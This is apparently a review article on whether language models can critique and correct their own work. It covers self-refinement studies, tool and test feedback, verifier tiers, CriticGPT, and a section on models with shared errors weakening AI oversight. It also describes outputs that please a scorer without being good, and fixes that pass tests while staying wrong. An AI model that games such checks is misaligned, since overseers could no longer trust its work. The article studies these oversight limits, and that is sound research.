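Three versions of DeepSeek-R1 recovered silently in this way in 55% to 78% of school maths problems and corrected the mistake openly in fewer than 6%. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, recovered silently in 20.1% and openly in 42.7%. The models might have memorised the answers, or ignored the faulty working and started again. Phan and colleagues tested the first explanation with unpublished problems and the second by hiding the question, so that the model had only the faulty working. Silent recovery persisted in both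 tests.

They then averaged the network's activity over runs with silent recovery and over ordinary runs, and called the difference, a list of numbers, the critique vector. A simple classifier could tell the two kinds of run apart almost perfectly, but that could be because only one kind followed faulty working. More convincingly, runs that recovered also differed from runs that did not, although both followed faulty working. When the researchers translated the vector into words, the closest matches included "Wait", "Nope" and the Chinese for "but actually".

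Adding the vector to the network's activity raised the models' accuracy at finding errors in a set of difficult maths solutions by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered their accuracy. In a few cases, including some with Qwen3-4B, adding the vector also led the model to reject more correct solutions. The vector may therefore partly make a model more likely to reject any solution, rather than better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, though the overall balance between errors caught and correct solutions rejected still improved.

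On ordinary benchmarks with no planted errors, adding the vector helped only a little. It raised accuracy in 7 of 16 comparisons, made no difference in 7 and lowered it in 2. Silent recovery was also rare in ordinary runs. On the school maths problems, the models reached the right final answer in only about 5% to 11% of the cases where their own working had gone wrong. One likely reason is that the planted errors were mostly in problems the models could otherwise solve, while their natural errors occur more often in problems they find hard.

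## Does revising after self-critique improve the answer?

A model that can find some of its own errors may still do worse after revising, because it also turns some right answers into wrong ones (regressions). In intrinsic self-correction, one model answers a question, criticises its answer and revises it without outside information. The change in accuracy depends on the share of answers that were right at first (p), the share of wrong answers that the revision corrects (f), and the share of right answers that it makes wrong (b).

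A share p(1 − b) of the answers were right and stay right, and a share (1 − p)f were wrong and become right, so

new accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f

If a model's initial accuracy is p, and revision repairs a fraction f of its wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of its right ones, revision raises accuracy only when f(1 − p) exceeds bp, or equivalently when p is below f/(f + b). For example, if a model repairs 20% of its wrong answers and breaks 5% of its right ones, the break-even accuracy is 0.20/0.25, or 80%. Revision would raise its accuracy from 60% to 65%, but would lower it from 95% to about 91%, because at 95% there are few wrong answers to repair and many right ones to break.

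A strong model has few wrong answers to repair, so it can gain from revision only if it hardly ever breaks a right one. At 95% accuracy, the share of wrong answers it repairs must be more than 19 times the share of right answers it breaks. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both shares on Game of 24, a puzzle in which the solver combines four numbers to make 24. Their percentages correspond to a set of 98 puzzles. GPT-4o solved 17 at first, then repaired 27 of its 81 failures and broke 11 of its 17 successes, ending with 33. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, solved 83 at first, then repaired 5 of its 15 failures and broke 37 of its successes, ending with 51. Both models repaired a third of their wrong answers, and DeepSeek-R1 broke a smaller share of its right ones (45% against 65%), but its score fell because it started with many more right answers to break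 and fewer wrong ones to repair.

### Early reports of gains

Saunders and colleagues (2022) compared revision with and without critiques by measuring how often the revised summary was better than the original. They kept a revision only if the model judged it less likely to be flawed than the original, so the model could keep a good summary unchanged.

Large models' revisions were clearly better than the original summaries, whether or not the models revised from a critique. Neither kind of revision helped small models much, and they were exceptionally bad at revising from a critique when they couldn't keep the original. Revising with a critique seemed to beat revising without one only when the model could choose among several critiques.

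Choosing among several critiques takes extra computation, so the researchers also tested methods that used roughly the same amount without critiques. Having the model write eight summaries from scratch and keep the one it judged best worked about as well as revising with the best critique. Having it write eight revisions without a critique and keep the best was possibly better. The results were noisy, but they suggest that the critiques may have had no advantage over other uses of the same computation.

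Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) popularised the idea in *Self-Refine* by showing that it could work without training. They gave GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 a few examples of feedback that identified particular phrases to change and proposed a concrete action. Each model then criticised and revised its own work for up to four rounds, with all its earlier drafts and critiques in its prompt. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. It then criticises the program as slow, proposes the formula N(N + 1)/2, and uses it in the revision.

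The method improved results on six of seven tasks. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model made faster rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. When GPT-4 wrote a sentence containing up to 30 given words, its coverage score rose from 15% to 45%. Mathematics was the exception, with gains of 0.2 points or less for all three models. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good, so the feedback gave it nothing to fix. Maths gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

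Madaan and colleagues report an average gain of about 20 points, but this figure mixes two kinds of measurement. For programs, a gain of 8.7 points means that the share that ran faster rose by 8.7 percentage points. For chat replies, a judge compared the original with the revision, so if revisions win 60% of the time and originals win 40%, that counts as a gain of 20 points.

Self-Refine also tested how much the critique itself contributed. On inventing acronyms, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 with its first attempt, 48.0 when it revised without feedback, 54.0 with vague feedback and 56.4 with specific feedback. Feedback accounted for more than half of the total improvement, and vague feedback was enough to produce most of that gain. Specific feedback mattered much more when the task was to reverse the sentiment of a review. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with vague feedback and 0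 with none.

### The case against

Later that year, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argued that much of the reported success came from how researchers ran the tests. Some studies of reasoning had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. This sets b in the formula to zero, so accuracy can't fall. It also helps the model with multiple-choice questions, since learning that an option is wrong leaves fewer to choose from. Huang and colleagues ran the same tests with and without the key.

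| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | One round without it | Two rounds without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

The GPT-4 figures come from samples of 200 questions, so a fall of four points is eight questions. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets of more than 1,200 questions, so its steep drop on common sense is much less likely to be chance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it towards one of them.

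The wording of the review request also affected accuracy. Llama 2 initially scored 62.0% on school maths. A prompt to assume the answer could be right or wrong and report any serious problems lowered its score to 43.5% after one round, while a prompt to verify the answer and explain lowered it only to 58.0%. None of the wordings tested improved on the first answers.

Huang and colleagues also objected that critique methods are usually compared with a single answer, which takes less computation. They tested a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT criticise one another's answers. With nine responses in total, the debate scored 83.0% on school maths, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But self-consistency, which takes the most common of several independent answers, scored 88.2% with nine answers. Most of the benefit of debate may therefore come from having several answers to compare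 rather than from the criticism.

In Self-Refine's task of writing with a long list of required words, ChatGPT's reported score rose from 44% to 67% after revision. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the original prompt did. With a clearer original prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revising lowered this to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the literature in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no study that showed successful self-correction using only feedback from a prompted model, except on a few tasks exceptionally well suited to self-correction. They found better results with reliable external feedback or large-scale training for self-correction.

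Huang and colleagues blamed the failures mainly on models' inability to judge whether their reasoning is right, but small models may also be bad at explaining a mistake they know about. *More Yap Less Meaning* (Igitkhanian and Arakelyan, 2026) tested models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on questions they had answered wrongly. It showed each model the correct answer, asked it to write itself a hint that did not reveal the answer, and had it try again with the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, even though the models retried only wrong answers and so could not lose any correct ones. Some of those retries would presumably have succeeded without a hint. Longer hints tended to go with smaller gains, and many of them were repetitive or drifted off the problem.

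### Which tasks benefit?

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) accept that self-correction is generally unreliable and ask which kinds of task it suits. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Gemini Pro. The Gemini Pro results combine two versions, because Google withdrew the first during the experiment.

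Three of the six benchmarks have right and wrong answers. The first is a set of 234 satisfiability puzzles, the same kind of logic puzzle as 3-SAT. The second consists of 400 multiple-choice questions and about 500 open ones from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The third consists of 200 multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The other three are the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames, with 200 to 400 games each.

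For the puzzles and games, the model answered, then was given its own answer and told to check it and either keep or change it. For BBEH and HLE, the model wrote a separate critique before revising. The published BBEH prompt tells the critic not to assume the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. If the critic finds none, the reviser should keep the original logic.

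The table gives accuracy before and after revision. The numbers in brackets are the shares of all questions gained through repairs and lost to regressions.

| Test | Mistral Large | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 34.6 → 65.0 (+32.5, −2.1) | 75.6 → 93.6 (+17.9, −0) | 78.6 → 92.7 (+14.5, −0.4) | 60.7 → 82.9 (+22.6, −0.4) | 97.0 → 100 (+3.0, −0) |
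| BBEH, open | 17.0 → 25.7 (+12.7, −4.1) | 28.8 → 31.9 (+9.9, −6.8) | 35.3 → 47.0 (+14.1, −2.4) | 38.2 → 43.4 (+14.8, −9.6) | 80.9 → 82.3 (+1.8, −0.4) |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 27.8 → 26.5 (+8.5, −9.8) | 35.0 → 34.5 (+12.8, −13.3) | 39.0 → 42.8 (+7.0, −3.3) | 42.0 → 47.8 (+15.5, −9.8) | 84.0 → 85.1 (+4.0, −2.9) |
| HLE, multiple choice | 9.5 → 12.5 (+9.0, −6.0) | 11.0 → 13.5 (+11.0, −8.5) | 13.5 → 20.0 (+15.0, −8.5) | 16.5 → 23.5 (+15.5, −8.5) | 34.2 → 35.4 (+10.6, −9.3) |

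For Claude Haiku 4.5, the effect of revision depended heavily on the task. On satisfiability, it first solved 177 of the 234 puzzles, or 75.64%. Its revision repaired 42 of the 57 failures and broke nothing, so f was 74%, b was zero, and accuracy rose to 93.59%. On multiple-choice BBEH, it first answered 140 of 400 questions correctly, or 35.0%. Revision changed the outcome of 104 questions, repairing 51 wrong answers (12.75% of all the questions) and breaking 53 right ones (13.25%), so accuracy slipped to 34.5%. Here f was 51/260, or 20%, and b was 53/140, or 38%.

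On HLE, every model's score rose after revision, but four of the five models changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones. Haiku did this with 17 of its 22 right answers. Scores still rose because the models had so few right answers to lose. A blind guess on a question with five options is right 20% of the time, and those four models initially scored below that, so almost any change of answer might have helped. The gains on HLE are therefore weak evidence that the models found real faults.

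Stav and colleagues attribute the satisfiability results to how easy the answers are to verify. To test this further, they had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easy an answer is to verify and how much reasoning the task needs. Both ratings correlated with the average gain from revision (0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly). Revision raised scores by 16.2 points on logic puzzles about who lives in which house and by 7.9 on sorting words, but lowered them by 4.3 on recommending films.

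However, easy verification does not seem to be enough. Anyone can check a Game of 24 solution with simple arithmetic, yet DeepSeek-R1 changed 45% of its correct answers to wrong ones. The instructions may be one difference between the tasks. Stav and colleagues checked that their revision prompts added no new facts about the task, but the satisfiability revision prompt includes an instruction to check each clause, which the first prompt lacks. Huang and colleagues' objection about prompts may apply to part of the satisfiability gain. A fairer test would ask the model to check each clause before giving its first answer.

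The strongest model, Gemini Pro, gained little from revising. On multiple-choice BBEH, it corrected a quarter of its wrong answers and changed only about 3.5% of its right answers to wrong ones, which raised its score by one point. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while working out its first answer. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, found that even models without training in long reasoning can do this. When they planted errors in the working of a range of open models, the models often corrected the errors before finishing the same answer. This result is more encouraging than Tsui's finding of large blind spots.

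The word games allow many reasonable moves, and most changes in score were small. But Gemini Flash Lite's Wordle score rose from 0.088 to 0.275, on a scale where 1 means guessing the word on the first try and 0 means failing. Mistral's fell from 0.018 to 0.003 even though the revision step changed none of its guesses, so differences of that size can arise by chance. Scores rose in 31 of the study's 35 combinations of model and test, counting the two parts of BBEH separately, and 19 of those rises were statistically significant.

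Stav and colleagues did not include a compute-matched baseline. They compared revision, which took two or three calls to the model, with a single answer. They left voting among several fresh answers to future work, so it is unclear from their results whether revising was the best use of the extra calls. They also did not test long-form writing, summarising or programming, which are common uses of critics.

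### Refining old attempts or making new ones

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compares revision with fresh attempts more directly. In its method, a model writes eight solutions to a maths problem and revises each one over four rounds. In each round, the model continues or rewrites the working, criticises it and corrects it. The final answer is the most common of the eight. The paper compares this method with voting on eight unrevised solutions, and with a version that revises without writing critiques. The table shows the results on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for two Qwen models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 7 billion that specialises in mathematics.

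| Method | Calls to the model per problem | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 1 | 26.2% | 75.0% |
| Vote on eight solutions | 8 | 29.4% | 79.0% |
| Revise each without critiques, then vote | 72 | 55.6% | 80.4% |
| Revise each with critiques, then vote | 104 | 58.0% | 81.6% |

Revision nearly doubled the small model's score, but critiques added little to the improvement. The full method beat voting by 28.6 points, and the version without critiques beat it by 26.2.

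The methods compared start with the same number of solutions but do not use the same amount of computation. Based on the method's steps, the full version calls the model 13 times as often as voting and 44% more often than revision without critiques. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run voting with equal computation. They argue that more samples would mostly repeat the same ideas, and report that 32 solutions to a problem from AIME, a difficult school competition, fell into only about 2.5 groups on average. But a program grouped the solutions by overall text similarity, so two that differ in one decisive step could easily end up in the same group.

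Some of the gains from critiques also rest on very few problems. With critiques, the small model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from 0% to 6.67%. That is two problems out of 30, judging by the 3.33-point steps in the study's AIME scores. On AMC, another school competition, a rise from 27.5% to 32.5% is also two problems, apparently out of 40. The 2.4-point gain on MATH500 is about 12 problems out of 500. Across two models and five tests, the version with critiques scored higher in nine of the ten comparisons and tied in the other, which is better evidence than any of the AIME or AMC gains alone. Either the critiques or the extra computation probably helped a little.

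Individual revisions were unreliable. For some models and rounds, corrections made more answers wrong than they fixed. The method still succeeded because a vote among eight solutions can outweigh a few bad revisions. In one published example, a geometry problem with the answer 28°, one solution was right after the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth. The critic did not catch the change, but five of the eight solutions still ended at 28° and won the vote.

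Bilal and colleagues present another solution to the same problem as a success for the critic, but the answer was correct, at 28°, both before and after the revision. The critique's objection was that the working left out a right angle, though the problem mentions none. Its proposed equation, 124 + x + 90 = 180, would make the angle negative. The revision replaced the original argument without using that equation, but the new argument is also wrong. It treats the angles at B and C as equal in a triangle with AB = BC, when the equal angles are at A and C. A score based only on final answers would miss the errors in both the critique and the revision.

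### More rounds and too many changes

The formula also predicts that if a model kept revising, with the same repair rate f and regression rate b in every round, its accuracy would approach f/(f + b) from wherever it started. With a repair rate of 20% and a regression rate of 5%, a model that starts at 60% would reach 65%, 69% and 72% in three rounds, and would never pass 80%. A model that starts above 80% would decline towards it. Real rates change as the easy errors disappear, so this is only a rough guide.

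Gains from revision tend to shrink over successive rounds. In Madaan and colleagues' task of writing text with required words, the average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and 49.7 over three rounds. Wan and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first two or three rounds. Bilal and colleagues found no steady benefit from more rounds. With eight solutions per problem, the small Qwen model scored 25.0%, 27.5%, 32.5% and 27.5% on AMC after two, three, four and five rounds. A difference of 2.5 points is one problem. When the task was inventing acronyms, Madaan and colleagues saw revisions improve one quality and damage another, so they had the model score each quality and used the scores to choose which draft to keep.

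Some models revise nearly all of their answers. When Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed its clues in Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, it replaced 98.7% of them, and its average score fell from 0.990 to 0.889. Stav and colleagues suggest treating such a high revision rate as a warning that the prompt needs changing. But a high rate does not always do harm. Gemini Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues, and its score rose from 1.198 to 1.289.

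Wan and colleagues found harmful over-revision in reasoning models as well. Averaged over five reasoning tasks, one round of Self-Refine lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 73% to 70% and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 61%, while GPT-4o's rose from 34% to 36%. A few of their results should be treated with caution. For example, when o3-mini revised its Game of 24 answers using a checklist, its accuracy fell from 86.73% to exactly zero. A problem with the format of the answers seems more likely than a complete loss of ability.

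Wan and colleagues' own method replaces the critique with a description of the problem. The model lists the variables, the constraints and the type of problem, then writes a new solution using this description and its old answer. GPT-4o's average rose from 34% to 51%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 69% to 72%. On Game of 24, GPT-4o-mini corrected 50 of its 60 wrong answers and changed only 2 of its 38 right answers to wrong ones. Using the description prompt to produce the answer directly, without writing the description first, was less accurate on both AIME tests they used.

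## What changes when feedback comes from tests, tools or another model?

A model that criticises its own answer has only the question, the answer and what it learned in training. External feedback can add information that the model lacks. For example, a search engine can supply a fact it never learned, and running a program can reveal that it crashes on empty input. With this information, the model can fix more of its wrong answers and break fewer of its right ones when it revises.

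*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) estimates how much feedback helps models fix flawed responses. A large and a small model each revised the responses, once with feedback on the flaw and once without. On 1,000 examples described in the paper as naturalistic, the large model fixed the problem in 70% of cases without feedback and 89% with it. The small model's rate rose from 26% to 53%. The small model gained more percentage points, but feedback closed only 36% of its gap to a perfect score, compared with 63% of the large model's. These rates measure whether a revision solved the reported problem, so they could miss new faults that the revision introduced.

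### Which sources deserve the most trust?

In *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that carry out research, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) sort checks into eight tiers. They ask whether passing a check means the claim is true, and how easily a system could pass without being right.

| Tier | Source of the verdict | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof assistant | The formal statement may differ from the intended claim |
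| 2 | Executable tests | The program may fail on other inputs |
| 3 | Physical experiment or simulator | The explanation of the result may be false |
| 4 | Retrieved sources | A real source may not support the conclusion |
| 5 | Learned score, such as a reward model's | The work may please the scorer without being good |
| 6 | Human expert | Persuasive work may mislead the expert |
| 7 | Agreement between models, or records of their work | The models may share an error |
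| 8 | A model's judgement, of its own work or another's | The model may have the same blind spot as the generator |

A proof assistant ranks first because it rejects invalid proofs, however persuasive they are. But it doesn't check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. If a language model translated the statement, that translation gets only a much weaker check. One system can therefore belong to several tiers, and Ding and colleagues warn that its best-checked result may make the others seem more credible than they are.

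A program can also confirm that a quotation appears in the cited document, and *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a standard record that would let an auditor repeat this check later. Deciding whether the document supports the conclusion is harder and requires judgement. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an AI report on a chest X-ray can point to a real opacity and still reach the wrong diagnosis.

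The ranking reflects the survey's judgement of the literature, since no experiment compared all eight tiers. Its top and bottom seem sound, but the middle is debatable. Ding and colleagues rank human experts below learned scores, apparently because they care more about how automatic and independent a check is than about how much the checker knows. Yet they also describe learned scores as open to attack, and a specialist may well notice a kind of error that was missing from a reward model's training data.

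### A loop with a failing test

Tayal and colleagues describe a coding agent that edits a program, runs the tests, reads the error messages, criticises its own work and revises it. An invented example shows what each step contributes. A shop gives 10% off orders of £50 or more, and a model has to write a function that calculates an order's price.

1. The generator writes a function that takes the price of one item and the quantity. By mistake, it gives the discount only if a single item costs £50 or more.
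2. A test orders three items at £20 each. The order comes to £60, so the customer should pay £54. The function returns £60, and the test fails.
3. The critic reads the code and the failure together. It reports that the function compares £50 with the price of one item when it should use the total.
4. The generator changes the comparison.
5. The test runs again. The function returns £54, and the test passes.

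The test showed only that the function returned £60 when it should have returned £54, so the critic still had to work out why. Tayal and colleagues consider this the main weakness of feedback from tools, because a model can receive an accurate report and misidentify the cause. Here, a careless critic might conclude that the £50 threshold is too high and suggest £20. The function would then return £54 and pass the test, but it would also charge £27 for a £30 item that should be full price. A second test with that order would expose the bad fix.

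The critic in this example could read the code. Ding and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wang and Wang in which the people giving feedback to a coding agent could see only its programs' output. With this feedback, the agent never completed a full task. Many different faults can produce the same output, so the reviewers couldn't tell which one to report. The agent made progress again once the feedback could draw on the code.

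A passing test shows that the program gives the expected output for one input. The expected output may itself be wrong, for example if it gives a non-member a discount that the shop meant only for members. The test also doesn't check whether the program is secure or easy to maintain. Similarly, an equation that predicts new measurements well may still not be the true physical law, because many equations can fit the same data.

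### Does the tool or the second look do the work?

An early experiment in *CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of tool feedback from that of the model's own critique. ChatGPT answered a question, used a tool to check its answer, wrote a critique and revised, for up to three or four rounds. For factual questions, the tool was Google, and the model read at most 400 characters from the top result. For mathematics, the model wrote a short program, and a Python interpreter returned its result or error message. In a second condition, the model followed the same procedure without the tool.

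| Test | First answer | Revised without the tool | Revised with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (facts) | 51.8% | 55.2% | 62.0% |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 72.9% | 73.5% | 75.1% |
| HotpotQA (facts from several sources) | 32.7% | 33.1% | 40.3% |
| GSM8k (school maths) | 72.5% | 77.0% | 78.2% |
| SVAMP (school maths) | 82.0% | 82.0% | 83.3% |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0% | 87.0% | 89.0% |

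Search accounts for most of the improvement on factual questions. On HotpotQA, the model gained 0.4 points without search and 7.6 with it. The TriviaQA result is less certain because each factual test had 500 questions, and the model answered only eight more correctly with search than without it.

In mathematics, the interpreter added at most two points. It showed what the program calculated, but the model had no correct answer to compare it with. An interpreter can expose a crash or an absurd result, but not a wrong number that looks plausible. The test in the shop example is much more informative because somebody had already worked out that the order should cost £54.

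Access to information does not explain all of the gain on facts either. When ChatGPT searched while composing its answer, it scored 52.0% on AmbigNQ, 63.7% on TriviaQA and 39.1% on HotpotQA. It scored higher on all three when it answered first and checked afterwards. On TriviaQA, it did worse when it searched from the start than when it didn't search at all, perhaps because a poor search result can displace something the model already knew.

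Gou and colleagues also compared revising answers after criticism with generating fresh ones. They used the answer key to choose which answers to revise and to pick the best fresh one. With ChatGPT, revision scored 3.3 points higher on average, though slightly lower on TriviaQA. The fresh answers were generated without access to search, so the critic had more information.

The third experiment used a program that scores text for offensiveness. ChatGPT wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, and the researchers measured how often at least one scored above 50%. Revising with the program's scores cut this rate from 19.2% to 4.0%, whereas revising without them raised it to 22.3%. But the same program supplied the feedback and measured the outcome, so the result shows that ChatGPT can lower a score it can see. People might not agree that the text became less offensive.

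### Reliable checkers against self-checking

A stronger test uses problems for which a simple program can judge any solution correctly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested GPT-4 on 100 problems in each of four tasks: Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Graph colouring means assigning colours to points so that no two linked points match. Blocksworld means planning moves that stack blocks in a required order, and Mystery Blocksworld disguises the same kind of problem with unrelated words.

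GPT-4 either checked its own solutions or received a verdict from a checking program, for up to 15 rounds. In a third setup, it simply answered the original question repeatedly until the program accepted an answer.

| Task | First answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program answers right or wrong | Program names the first error | 15 fresh attempts | 25 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% | 42% |
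| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% | 14% |

When GPT-4 checked its own answers, its score fell in three tasks, largely because it rejected correct answers. In separate tests, it rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. The loop therefore replaced correct solutions with worse ones. GPT-4's critiques of colourings often described links that did not exist. Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans.

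The program never rejects a correct solution, so a loop that uses it can't discard one. Huang and colleagues object to using an answer key to decide when to stop the loop. Their objection doesn't apply here, because the program needs only the problem and the proposed solution.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the benefit comes from making many guesses and reliably recognising a good one. The results on three of the tasks support this, but those on Blocksworld do not. There, naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%, well above the 72% that GPT-4 reached with 25 fresh attempts. The same kind of detail did not help in Mystery Blocksworld, possibly because GPT-4 could act on a specific criticism only when it understood what the words referred to.

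These self-checking results are old, and Stav and colleagues found that newer models improved when they reviewed their own answers to satisfiability puzzles. But reasoning models can still change correct answers to wrong ones, as DeepSeek-R1 did on Game of 24. A program that checked the answers would have prevented those errors.

### Is a second model an independent check?

For most work no such program exists, and a second model is the obvious substitute. It may know things that the generator doesn't, but it can't correct an error that it shares. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure this overlap on multiple-choice questions as

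(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. The measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, but this simplified example uses only their final answers. Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 five-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right on 64 questions and choose the same wrong option on about one, so chance agreement is 65%. If they are actually both right on 72 and share a wrong answer on seven, they agree on 79%. The overlap is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which is (0.79 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or 0.4.

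Now let one model answer the questions and the other act as critic, objecting whenever its own answer differs.

| Errors of the two models | Wrong answers the critic misses | Right answers the critic rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 1 of 20 (5%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Overlapping | 7 of 20 (35%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

The overlapping critic raises half as many false alarms but misses seven times as many errors. A user who sees only the objections might prefer this critic, because false alarms are easier to notice than missed errors.

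Goel and colleagues found signs of this problem when they had nine models judge the answers of 39 others to 8,707 exam questions, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled its own. More accurate models also tend to resemble a capable judge, but the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, the largest Qwen2.5 judge accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, although the small model had scored 41% and the large one 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions. The judge probably accepted many wrong answers from both. The effect also appeared between models from different developers, so it goes beyond a model's preference for its own text.

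Choosing a critic from another company may therefore not be enough, and it may have become less effective over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when the models came from different developers. They caution that their results are correlations and come mainly from multiple-choice tests, so the overlap in written critiques could be larger or smaller. The paper appeared in February 2025 and does not show whether the trend has continued in current models.

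Adding more critics has the same weakness. Tayal and colleagues report that when models share biases, debate between them produces redundant agreement, and that current debate methods do not consistently beat simpler single-model methods.

A critic's error rate on one set of problems also seems to be a poor guide to its error rate on another. In a small, single-author pilot study, Kadaboina had the same panel of models review code for 100 problems, and its false-alarm rate differed by about 40 percentage points between collections of problems. Kadaboina suspects that the quality of the reference solutions explains much of the difference, which would mean that some of the apparent false alarms were real faults in code that counted as correct. The study can't rule out that the review instructions suited one collection better.

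### When the generator doesn't use correct feedback

Even a perfect critic can't guarantee a better result. *Feedback Friction* tested this with five models from the Llama and Claude families on nine sets of questions. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer, wrote feedback, and a filter removed the answer from the text. The tested model then tried again, with up to ten attempts in total.

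Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, the best models remained 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the sound feedback. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%.

Better feedback did help on AIME. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with explanations from GPT-4.1 mini, 26.7 points (eight of 30 problems) more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. Together with the Blocksworld result, this suggests that a specific critique can help much more than a right-or-wrong judgment, at least on problems the generator can nearly solve.

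The researchers had another model, o4-mini, review the full history of each problem that Claude 3.7 never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of these failures to Claude not applying good feedback, depending on the test and the version of Claude. Human checkers agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. The 100% figure comes partly from AIME, where only a few problems can have remained unsolved. On two of the four tests, o4-mini attributed another 25% to 31% of failures to poor feedback, so GPT-4.1 mini sometimes wrote an unhelpful critique even though it had the answer.

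Some of the failures seem to come from models repeating rejected answers. On multiple-choice questions, they often returned to the same one or two wrong options. With four options, a model that never repeated a rejected answer would be right by its fourth attempt. The researchers therefore had two of the Llama models generate 25 answers in each round and discarded those that had already been rejected. This raised accuracy, but not to the target. Making the answers more random did little on its own.

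Other failures may come from a lack of ability. In one task, the models had to multiply numbers under unfamiliar rules, and none exceeded 20% after ten attempts. A model may identify the wrong step and still be unable to correct it, and the study's classification doesn't separate this from ignoring the advice.

In the study, these failures showed no clear link to the model's confidence, its familiarity with the topic or the number of steps in the problem. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Giving a sound critique to another generator may therefore help when the first fails to act on it, though the researchers did not test this.

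## Do model critics find real bugs and improve code?

Code suits experiments on critics because people can often check whether a reported bug is real by running the program. The founding experiment is *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), in which OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to review ChatGPT's code. OpenAI wanted to help ChatGPT's contractors, whose ratings are used to train it, catch more bugs. CriticGPT receives a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one.

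In the paper's main example, a user asks for a Python function that opens a file only if it is in the directory /safedir. ChatGPT's function checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT quotes that line and writes that similarly named directories or symbolic links (files that point to another location) could defeat the check. A file in /safedir_private, for example, would pass because its path begins with the same characters. CriticGPT suggests comparing the directories the two paths have in common, or using a more robust method.

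The criticism is right, but the fix is incomplete. Comparing common directories would block /safedir_private, but a link inside /safedir could still lead outside it. CriticGPT also criticized the function for opening files as read-only, though the user never asked to write to them. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT overstated the severity of its other comments on this program.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

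Most of the training data came from bugs that contractors planted on purpose.

1. A contractor edits a ChatGPT program to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. In one example, a function should create several separate empty lists. The contractor makes it repeat a single list, so that a change to one appears in all of them.
2. The contractor checks that an existing model critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not enforce this rule strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler.
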